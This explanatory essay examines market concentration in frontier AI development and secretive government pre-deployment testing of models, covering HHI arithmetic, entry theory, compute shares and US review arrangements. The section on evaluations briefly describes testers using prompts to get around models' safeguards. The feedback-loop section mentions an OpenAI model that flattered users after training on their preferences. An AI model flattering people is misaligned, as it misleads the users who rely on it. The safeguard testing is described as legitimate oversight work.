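# Concentration of frontier AI development and closed government testing of AI models

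## Frontier developers, market concentration and government testing: the background

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build these models. Governments have begun to test them before release, partly out of concern that they could help people break into computer systems, and much of this testing is not public. In 2026 the United States set up a review for the models with the strongest hacking abilities but did not publish its rules.

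"General-purpose" means one model can write software, summarise a contract and look for security holes. A program that only plays chess is not a frontier model, however well it plays. A company trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips until the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, settle at useful values. In the industry, "compute" means the chips and the processing they do, both during training and in everyday use afterwards.

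### Who builds frontier models

Frontier models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to the definition Adam Conner adopts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category when a rival releases a better one. The number of frontier developers, the companies that train these models, also depends on how far behind the leader a company can fall and still count.

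On a strict definition, there are three frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Conner says have a clear lead. A looser definition gives at least nine, because it adds a second tier of American companies and the Chinese developers. Conner lists Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in the second tier, and Elon Musk's xAI belongs with them, since it signed a government agreement on frontier testing in May 2026. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

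The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The American leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the parameters of their best models on their own or rented machines and sell access. This difference matters for competition because customers can run an open-weight model without buying anything from its developer. It also matters for testing because a company that sells access can withdraw a model if a tester finds something alarming, but a developer can't recall open weights that people have already copied.

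### The four layers of the supply chain

A person who asks a chatbot a question uses the products of several industries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, divides them into five segments in its 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Four form a chain from the factory to the user, and data is a separate segment.

| Layer | What firms supply | What keeps newcomers out | Main risks to competition |
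|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for AI, and the equipment to make them | High fixed costs, long development times, customers' existing software | Dependence on a few suppliers, who may serve large customers first |
| Cloud computing | Rented compute in data centres | Capital costs, and the trouble of moving to another provider | Cloud companies bundle or favour their own AI services |
| Models | Trained models, as a paid service or a download | Cost of training, feedback from existing users, reputation | A lasting lead for a few firms, and selective access to the best models |
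| Applications | Chat assistants, coding tools and other finished products | User habits, default settings, exclusive distribution deals | One product takes over a whole use |

Saying that AI is concentrated means little without specifying a layer, because each layer has its own sellers and buyers. A developer unhappy with the price of chips cannot buy a chatbot instead, so competition among chatbot companies does not restrain a chip maker's prices. Concentration can differ greatly even between neighbouring layers. According to the OECD's evidence, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, while developers of language models overtook one another every few months.

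The layers do affect one another, though, mainly through vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of the chain. Google designs chips, rents out compute, trains models and runs applications. An independent developer may have to rent its compute from a company that sells a competing model, and that company could charge it more or serve it last. Economists call this foreclosure when it shuts the rival out of something it needs. The OECD's economists also use the term for access to models, because large incumbents in fields such as cybersecurity and finance may pull ahead of smaller competitors if only selected companies can use the most capable models. Government decisions about early access can therefore affect competition several steps down the chain.

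### How economists measure concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market. It is measured from market share, a firm's percentage of all sales in that market, and most of the arguments start with how to define the market. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a teaching note on high-tech industries, recalls that Jeff Bezos told Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1 per cent of a $25 trillion global market. That market was all of retail, and Amazon's share of online shopping in the United States was many times larger. Both figures can be right, but a regulator who defines the market as all of retail will see no problem.

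The boundaries are even harder to draw for AI models. Companies with expensive products look larger when measured by dollar sales, those that give a chatbot away when measured by users, and those that serve automated software when measured by tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and the unit in which developers usually charge). An open-weight model run on a company's own computers may generate no sales, so a revenue table can leave it out.

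Once an analyst has settled on a market, the standard summary is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. Squaring and adding their shares gives an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Five firms with 20 per cent each give 5 × 400 = 2,000. A single firm with the whole market gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000, and a very large number of tiny firms gives a figure near zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in the four-firm market has 40 per cent of sales but accounts for more than half of the HHI. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, which is easier to picture. For the four-firm market, that number is 3.3.

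The US agencies that review mergers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), regard a market that scores between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. A market of five equal firms is therefore highly concentrated, while one of six, at 1,667, is moderately concentrated.

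Under *Guideline 1* of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission presume a merger illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². If the two smaller firms in the four-firm market merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, and the presumption would apply.

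These thresholds are policy choices. The agencies first set the 1,800 threshold in 1982, raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. In February 2025, after a change of administration, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, remarking that wholesale rewriting is slow and expensive.

Agencies use the thresholds only to decide when to be suspicious of a merger, and a company that grows to 60 per cent of the market by making a better product breaks no rule. A high HHI also does not prove that customers pay too much. To judge that, an analyst needs to know how firms behave and whether newcomers could challenge them. The second depends on barriers to entry, which are anything that makes it costly, slow or impossible for a new firm to start competing. Customers may be better off in a market with three sellers and low barriers than in one with six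 sellers and high barriers. The OECD's economists therefore put more weight on whether AI markets stay contestable, meaning open to challengers over time, than on market shares at one moment.

They also note that data on shares in the model layer are hard to find. Where shares are difficult to measure, the merger guidelines let the agencies count the significant competitors instead. For frontier models, the analyst still has to decide which developers are close enough to the frontier to include.

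### What a government pre-deployment evaluation is

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its general release. Testers might ask the model to find a flaw in software and write code to exploit it. They might also use prompts to try to get around its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.

In the United States the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with testing agreements, which already included OpenAI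 and Anthropic. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model's refusal to write attack code reveals little about whether it is able to, and a determined criminal may find a way around the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.

The centre's name has changed again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains. By November CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the older name is still the familiar one. More importantly, the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White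 House office, which raises a question about how independent the centre is as a tester.

Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests models with their developers' cooperation. Private and non-profit groups, independent of both the developer and the government, do similar work as third-party evaluators.

Evaluations benefit both the government and developers. The government learns what a model can do before criminals and foreign states have it, and gains time to fix weak points in its own networks. It also learns how American models compare with foreign ones, which NIST lists among the purposes of the agreements. Developers get findings they can use to improve the product, and a single office to deal with. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds closer security cooperation with defence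 and civilian agencies to the benefits for developers, but says they may face more searching questions about a model's design and training data. It also sees a risk for the government, because federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models make an attractive target for attackers.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second arrangement on top of these agreements. In it, President Trump told several agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. A model that the director of the National Security Agency places above the threshold is a covered frontier model. Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which are organisations that the developer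 and the government choose together to use the model early. The arrangement is formally voluntary, but Conner argues that it amounts to licensing in practice.

The term "frontier model" refers to general capability, but whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" depends on a government decision about its cyber capability alone. A leading model that was mediocre at hacking could therefore stay outside the review, as could a model with alarming skill in biology.

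### Rules, methods and results

Closed testing is government testing whose rules, methods or results are not public. It helps to distinguish these three. For example, few people would call a driving test secret, because its rules and marking scheme are public, even though the examiner gives the result only to the candidate.

The rules of review determine which models a government examines, who decides, how long the review lasts and what happens after a bad finding. For covered frontier models, these rules are set out in the review framework, which the administration completed in August 2026. It had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …*, still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who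 has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Without seeing the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated two companies the same way.

A test's methods are its tasks, the tools and number of attempts that a model gets, and the scoring. There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed hacking test could teach hackers, and a developer could inflate its model's score by training it on published questions. But secrecy also prevents other scientists from checking whether the test measures what the testers think it measures. Testers can describe their approach and withhold only the questions. UK AISI has published some technical material, including guidance about gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models, which Daws (2026) reported on in October in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation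 gaps*.

Test results are the scores, the weaknesses that testers found and the fixes that followed. They can contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, although a weakness no longer justifies secrecy once it is fixed. The Congressional Research Service found that the earlier US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing. Even when results are not public, the June order lets officials share their benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

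Frontier AI has few sellers, so a buyer who distrusts one developer's model has few alternatives. Independent laboratories can buy and take apart products in most industries, but they cannot do this with a model whose parameters stay on its developer's machines. The main outside check is testing by governments, which may see a model months before release and with its safeguards off. How concentrated is frontier AI development, and how does closed government testing affect accountability, science and competition?

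## Economic theory: why frontier development might concentrate, and why it might not

The number of frontier developers that can survive depends largely on what it costs to build a competitive model and how much customers will pay to use one. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, and each answer costs comparatively little after that. The training cost per customer therefore falls as the number of customers grows. Economists call this an economy of scale, and a strong one leaves room for only a few sellers.

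### A model of entry

Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, a handbook chapter, sets out the standard model. Firms decide whether to pay a fixed cost *F* to enter a market, and those that enter then decide how much to sell. The price falls in a straight line as they sell more:

P = a − bQ

Here *Q* is the total quantity all firms produce, *a* is the price at which nobody buys, and *b* is the drop in price for each extra unit. The marginal cost, *c*, is the cost of producing each unit. For AI, *F* is roughly the cost of developing a model and *c* the cost of answering a prompt.

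Each of *n* identical firms chooses its own quantity *q* and takes the others' quantities as given. An extra unit earns the firm P − c, but it also lowers the price of the units the firm already sells, which costs it *bq*. The firm stops expanding when these amounts are equal. Since Q = nq, it ends up selling (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units at a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1) each. Multiplying quantity by margin and subtracting the fixed cost gives each firm's profit:

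(a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) − F

Firms enter until one more would make a loss. Suppose (a − c)²/b, which represents the size of demand, is $100 billion. Before fixed costs, a single firm would then earn $25 billion, and two firms would earn $11.1 billion each.

| Fixed cost | Firms the market supports | Each firm's profit before the fixed cost | Margin, as a share of a − c | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9 | $1 billion | 10% | 1,111 |
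| $4 billion | 4 | $4 billion | 20% | 2,500 |
| $16 billion | 1 | $25 billion | 50% | 10,000 |

A sixteenfold rise in the fixed cost thus turns a market of nine firms into a monopoly, but only because demand stays constant. If demand also rose sixteenfold, to $1.6 trillion, the market would still support nine firms. The number of firms depends on the ratio of the fixed cost to the size of the market, so rising training costs alone don't predict concentration.

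The best-known work on how this applies to AI is *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by the economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They expect the market to grow quickly too, and say it is unclear whether the required investment or the expected profits will rise faster.

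The number of firms also depends on how hard they compete. In the model above, each firm holds back some output to keep the price up. If firms instead sell identical products and undercut one another, two are enough to drive the price down to marginal cost, and neither recovers its fixed cost. Tougher competition therefore supports fewer firms, so a price war can be a sign of strong competition and still lead to concentration. Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to this case in 2024, when many observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly describes open-weight rivals pushing prices towards marginal cost while developers still spend huge sums on infrastructure, talent and compute. A developer in that position needs a distinctive product or investors willing to wait a long time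 for a return.

People also use "natural monopoly" in two ways. In the technical sense, it is an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. The example meets that definition even when nine firms enter, because a single firm could produce the same output and pay the $1 billion fixed cost once instead of nine times. In the looser sense, it is a market with room for only one firm. The example fits this sense only if the fixed cost exceeds $11.1 billion.

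Those nine may be too many. Polo shows that when products are identical, free entry brings in more firms than is best for society, because each new firm pays the fixed cost again, partly to take customers from existing firms. When products differ, customers also gain from the variety, and the theory gives no general answer about whether too many firms enter.

In theory, even a monopolist has to charge a low price if a rival could enter, take its customers and leave without a loss. This requires that the rival has the same technology and can recover its investment, that customers can switch freely, and that the incumbent is slow to change its price. Frontier AI fits these conditions badly, because a developer that gives up can resell its chips but can't recover what it spent on training an unwanted model, and an incumbent can change its prices overnight.

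### When developers choose the fixed cost

Each developer decides how much to spend on a frontier model, and its rivals' spending affects how much is enough. The fixed cost is therefore not set in advance like the price of a licence, which is how this section has treated it so far. John Sutton of the London School of Economics built a theory around such outlays, which economists call endogenous sunk costs. They are endogenous because competition determines them, and sunk because a firm can't get the money back.

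Polo illustrates the theory with a simple model of advertising by the economist Richard Schmalensee, which works equally well for research that improves a product. The price is fixed, and firms compete for customers by spending. If firm *i* spends Aᵢ, its market share is

Aᵢ^γ / (A₁^γ + A₂^γ + … + Aₙ^γ)

The exponent γ measures how strongly customers respond. A firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two-thirds of the market if γ is 1, and four-fifths if γ is 2. When γ is 1 or less, a growing market admits more and more firms. When γ is above 1, the number of firms approaches a ceiling, however large the market becomes:

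n = γ/(γ − 1)

The ceiling is five firms if γ is 1.25, three if it is 1.5 and two if it is 2. If γ is 1.5 and the three firms have $90 billion a year between them after paying for production, each spends its entire $30 billion share on the race. If the market grows tenfold, each spends $300 billion, and a fourth firm still can't break even. In the entry model, demand that grew in step with costs kept nine firms in business. Here it doesn't help newcomers, because the growth in demand causes the extra spending.

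Evidence from other industries mostly supports the theory. Sutton developed it in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* for industries that compete through advertising, such as food processing. Robinson and Chiang (1996) compared many markets in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* and found that the least concentrated were those with exogenous sunk costs, meaning costs set by factors outside firms' control. Growth also lowered the minimum level of concentration faster in those markets.

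Sutton's later book on technology used a measure, alpha, of how much a firm can benefit from its research. *Technological concentrations*, a review in Times Higher Education, praised the book but described problems in fitting neat theories to messy evidence. Sharing technology can also loosen the limit. Anderson and Sheldon (2011), in *Endogenous R&D Investment and Market Structure*, added licensing to Sutton's theory, with agricultural biotechnology in mind. In their model, licensing reduced concentration, but even a very large market did not become perfectly competitive.

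For frontier AI, γ would measure how readily customers switch to a better model. A firm that needs contracts summarised may be happy with last year's best model, but a bank looking for security flaws in its software before attackers find them may pay a great deal for the best one available. Sutton's theory predicts fewer developers when more customers are like the bank.

### Feedback loops

A small lead can grow if it helps a developer build its next model. The most familiar way this could happen is through usage data. More users produce more conversations to train on, which improve the model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this loop real but limited, since user data is not the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data helps less than the one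 before.

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, go further in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They argue that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For this, well-designed problems matter more than having many users. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, as when an OpenAI model flattered people. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if models have to learn jobs such as an electrician's from real work.

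Revenue can produce a similar loop, because a developer with more sales can afford a larger training run. Outside investors weaken this loop by funding developers that have little revenue. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough.

They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which AI speeds up AI research. A developer whose internal models are better than its competitors' makes faster progress on the next version, so its lead widens as long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. At the extreme, a developer whose model could improve itself without human help might leave every competitor behind. For concentration, the size of the speedup matters less than the gap between the leader's tools and those its rivals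 can buy, because a coding model that everyone can rent speeds up everyone's research.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether this loop widens leads is indirect and mixed. *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economics consultancy Fideres, puts the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at around 85 per cent in 2025 and 91 per cent in 2026. Habit or better distribution could explain that rise without any research advantage. Goldstein and Salib report that open-weight developers consistently offer models as capable as frontier models were six months earlier. A strong research loop ought to lengthen that lag, though followers might keep pace for a while by copying. Formal theory offers little help so far. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), which works out how much a developer should spend on training, assumes a monopoly and leaves out self-improvement.

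User inertia strengthens all these loops, and Korinek and Vipra worry that together they could tip the market towards one or two firms. Digital platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses in the early 2000s before a shake-out left a few dominant companies. Today's rivalry among AI developers could end the same way. Fideres overstates Korinek and Vipra's view by citing them as predicting this outcome, which they call a "plausible concern".

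### Vertical integration

A developer can also gain an advantage from the businesses its owner or partner runs. Korinek and Vipra divide these into upstream businesses, which supply what a model needs, and downstream ones, which use the model. Microsoft was at the time both OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, an upstream role, and a builder of competing models. They think Microsoft could have used this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Owning a source of data can also give a developer an advantage. Google, Meta and xAI train on material from platforms that they or their sister companies own, while owners of large data collections increasingly block programs that gather their data for others.

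Downstream, Google and Microsoft have built AI into their office software. OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors, an early case of selective access. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, worry more about startups that build applications on another company's model. If the provider launches or buys a similar application, the startup depends on a competitor for its main input. Ramzanali and Wheeler would bar providers from discriminating unfairly in price, speed or quality of service.

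Integration also has benefits. If a chip maker and a developer each add a margin, the customer pays both, while a combined company may charge less in total. Integration can also create competition in a neighbouring layer of the supply chain. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly, but they leave integration out of their analysis for clarity. Their conclusion that AI is not a natural monopoly therefore applies to models on their own, and the risk of foreclosure by the owners of compute remains open.

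### How Korinek and Vipra changed their assessment

Korinek and Vipra published three main versions of their analysis in 14 months, and the market changed faster than the theory. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (September 2023), Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency towards natural monopoly in the most capable models. GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, and they suggested that its developer and others like it might need to be regulated like public utilities, with reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access. They already expected intense competition among less capable models.

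By the spring of 2024, the abstract of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) no longer included the term "natural monopoly". The paper described a "tendency towards concentration" and identified two leaders, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both scored about 90 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, while the next developer, Mistral, scored 81.

In November 2024 they described "fierce competition". Sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. The top model's expected win rate against the runner-up was only 55 per cent. They now saw concentration as a future risk, which they expected to come through market tipping or vertical integration.

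Their account of costs hardly changed. The economies of scale behind the September 2023 warning remained 14 months later, yet by then 16 developers had passed the old leader, so cost structure predicted the near future poorly. The count of 16 is less impressive than it looks, however, because it compares developers with a model released 20 months earlier. Customers were also slower to spread across developers. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's products and the Microsoft products built on its models took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI.

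### The case against natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib's essay replies to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who want the government to act before AI consolidates. They begin with the ratio of fixed cost to demand. By some estimates, training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib compare this with perhaps $5 billion for answering users' prompts and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, the cost of training is a modest part of the business and would not keep out a well-funded rival.

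But one training run is only part of the fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose a lot of money, and attribute the losses mostly to spending on research, development and growth. In Sutton's theory, this spending is what keeps other firms out. A newcomer has to match the whole research programme, including failed experiments and work on the next model.

**Falling costs.** Goldstein and Salib's case is stronger for developers just behind the frontier. They cite a 2024 estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure does too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work.

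This can be true even as the frontier gets more expensive. If costs halve every eight months, matching a one-year-old model takes about 35 per cent of what its developer paid. If the leader's spending has tripled in the meantime, the follower spends roughly a ninth as much as the leader now does. Goldstein and Salib compare the leader to a railway company whose advantage wouldn't last because the price its rivals paid to lay track halved every eight months.

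Followers also benefit from diminishing returns to compute. Suppose, for illustration, that performance rises with the tenth root of compute. Doubling performance would then take 1,024 times the compute, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79 per cent of its performance. Much of the dispute is about how much that 79 per cent is worth to customers. If they pay nearly as much for a model that is nearly as good, followers will keep the market competitive. If they strongly prefer the best model, followers compete in a separate, less profitable market, and Sutton's ceiling applies to the market for the best models.

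A developer can also catch up through distillation. It sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Vipra and Korinek mention an early example, Alpaca, an open model trained on the outputs of closed ones. In the entry model, distillation lowers the fixed cost for followers but not for the leader, so it makes entry easier for rivals and leadership less rewarding.

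Distillation does require access to the stronger model. A developer can close accounts that seem to be collecting answers to train another model, and if it opens its model only to selected organisations, no one else can distil it. Restricting access also strengthens the research loop, because the developer can use the model for its own research while rivals can't buy access to it. A long restriction could therefore protect a leader's position even if its only purpose were security.

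**Open weights.** Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so the price falls towards the cost of running it. The supply of these models depends on developers having a reason to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to because it makes its money from advertising, and that in early 2023 its model was too weak to attract attention any other way. A developer whose model reaches the frontier may prefer to charge for it.

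A free model still costs money to use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a survey in which 60 per cent of technology decision-makers reported lower implementation costs with open-source AI, but 48 per cent favoured proprietary tools because they brought results sooner.

Concentration does less harm if customers can switch. Goldstein and Salib note that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have different strengths, and that many people may pay for more than one. If so, a single product is unlikely to take the whole market. But *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on older research into switching costs, which found an "invest then harvest" pattern in which firms offer good terms to win customers, then exploit them once leaving has become hard. An individual may be able to change chatbots in a minute, but a company that has built its software and staff training around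 one model has more to redo. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards to make switching easier.

**Data.** Critics of intervention also deny that data protects incumbents for long. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, argues that an advantage counts as a barrier to entry in competition law only if it durably keeps rivals from entering and expanding. In 2023, Korinek and Vipra had already described the network effects as relatively minor, so their disagreement with the critics is fairly small. However, they see private data collections as a reason for developers to join up with large technology companies.

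**Market power and innovation.** Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is useful. They rely on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on innovation and growth. A company invests in a new product because it expects to earn more than its costs for a while, which is also the reasoning behind patents. It has little reason to improve if it faces no competition, but too much competition prevents it from recovering its investment. Goldstein and Salib think frontier AI may be close to the best level of competition, because about four leaders earn extra profits briefly before followers compete them away. They advise governments to do nothing for now, and above all not to regulate prices.

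The argument holds only if a developer's lead lasts long enough to pay for research but not long enough to exploit customers. If followers catch up in six months, a developer that spent $4 billion on a model must earn it back at a rate of $8 billion a year. Faster imitation lowers prices today but leaves developers less money for the next model. Goldstein and Salib do not estimate the best length of a lead, so their claim that today's concentration is near-optimal is a conjecture.

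They do not object to a small number of companies in itself. In a scenario they describe for 2045, four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but earn profit margins of only about 1 per cent. The companies would have almost no power over prices, despite an HHI of at least 2,500 among the four.

### What would count against each argument

Most of these arguments make predictions that prices, spending and release dates could contradict.

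| Argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Fixed costs limit the number of developers | Costs rise faster than revenue for several years, and no developer drops out |
| Competition in research spending keeps newcomers out | The market grows, and new developers reach the frontier on much smaller research budgets |
| Usage data entrenches the leader | Developers with few users overtake those with many |
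| Revenue entrenches the leader | Investors keep funding challengers that have few sales, and the challengers catch up |
| AI-assisted research widens leads | Followers' lag stays the same or shrinks as AI does more of the research |
| Vertical integration shuts out rivals | Integrated companies sell compute and model access to rivals on the same terms as to their own units |
| Falling costs let followers catch up | The cost of matching a year-old frontier model stops falling |
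| Distillation keeps followers close | Followers lag no further behind models they couldn't query than behind those they could |
| Open weights hold prices down | The best open-weight models improve, but closed developers raise prices without losing customers |
| Customers can switch easily | Business customers stay put when a rival offers a better model for less |
| Some market power funds innovation | Developers with the longest leads cut research and improve their models more slowly |

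## Measurements of compute, capital and partnership contracts

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Analysts call these five American companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

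Chip ownership does not show how much compute a frontier developer uses. Two of the three leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from cloud companies. The third, Google DeepMind, is part of Google, which owns the most chips, but about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and much of the rest runs products such as search and advertising.

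### Who uses the compute

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts chip counts into a common unit, the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. It divides a chip's peak number of simple calculations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation processor is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

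Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimates below for December 2025. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, a rough figure for all the AI compute running at the time. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
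| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five developers used about 38 per cent of the estimated 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and makers of image, biology and recommendation systems probably used most of the rest. The total is uncertain because it depends on how long a chip takes to go from sale to use. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and the estimate assumes a delay of three months. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running and the five developers used just over half.

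The choice of denominator affects the HHI even more. If these five developers were the whole market, their compute shares would give an HHI of about 2,200, well above the American threshold for high concentration. If their shares are instead measured against all AI compute, the five developers contribute only about 325 points.

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers together started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would reach 40 per cent after about two and a half years and roughly 80 per cent after five. Two years of data is too little to establish such a trend, and chip production would eventually limit the leaders' growth.

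### How the estimates are made

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips. *Methodology* explains how Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by estimated prices, then allocates the chips to buyers. Analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or about 21 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then checked whether Microsoft's total capital spending was large enough to make that plausible.

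Estimates of compute use need more guesswork. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from those figures and the power that each type of chip consumes. Dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute by likely rental prices gives a similar estimate.

The evidence on Anthropic's compute conflicts. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than 70 per cent of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for that year was reportedly just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added a lot of capacity late in the year, though the memo's figure is a competitor's guess. Google and Meta don't disclose how much compute their AI laboratories get, which is why the ranges for both are wide.

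Epoch AI produces the ranges by running a simulation many times with different plausible values for each uncertain number and reporting the middle 90 per cent of the results. When two companies' ranges overlap, their order may still be fairly certain, because some uncertainties affect both estimates in the same way. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than expected, the estimates for all its customers would rise.

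Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes chips smuggled into China. The estimates of compute use exclude the servers on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add about 25 per cent to each developer's total. A chip's peak speed is also an imperfect guide to how much useful work it does.

Announcements are an even poorer guide to operating capacity. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* put the capacity it had secured in the United States at more than 10 gigawatts, over five times what it had running at the end of 2025. OpenAI forecast internally that it would not be operating that much until 2027.

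### Nvidia and the cloud companies

Nvidia's chips provided above 60 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2026, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Most of the rest came from other kinds of AI chip that Google and Amazon design and mostly use in their own data centres. The OECD's figure for Nvidia's share in 2023, about 90 per cent, is much higher mainly because it covers only graphics processors, which leaves out these chips.

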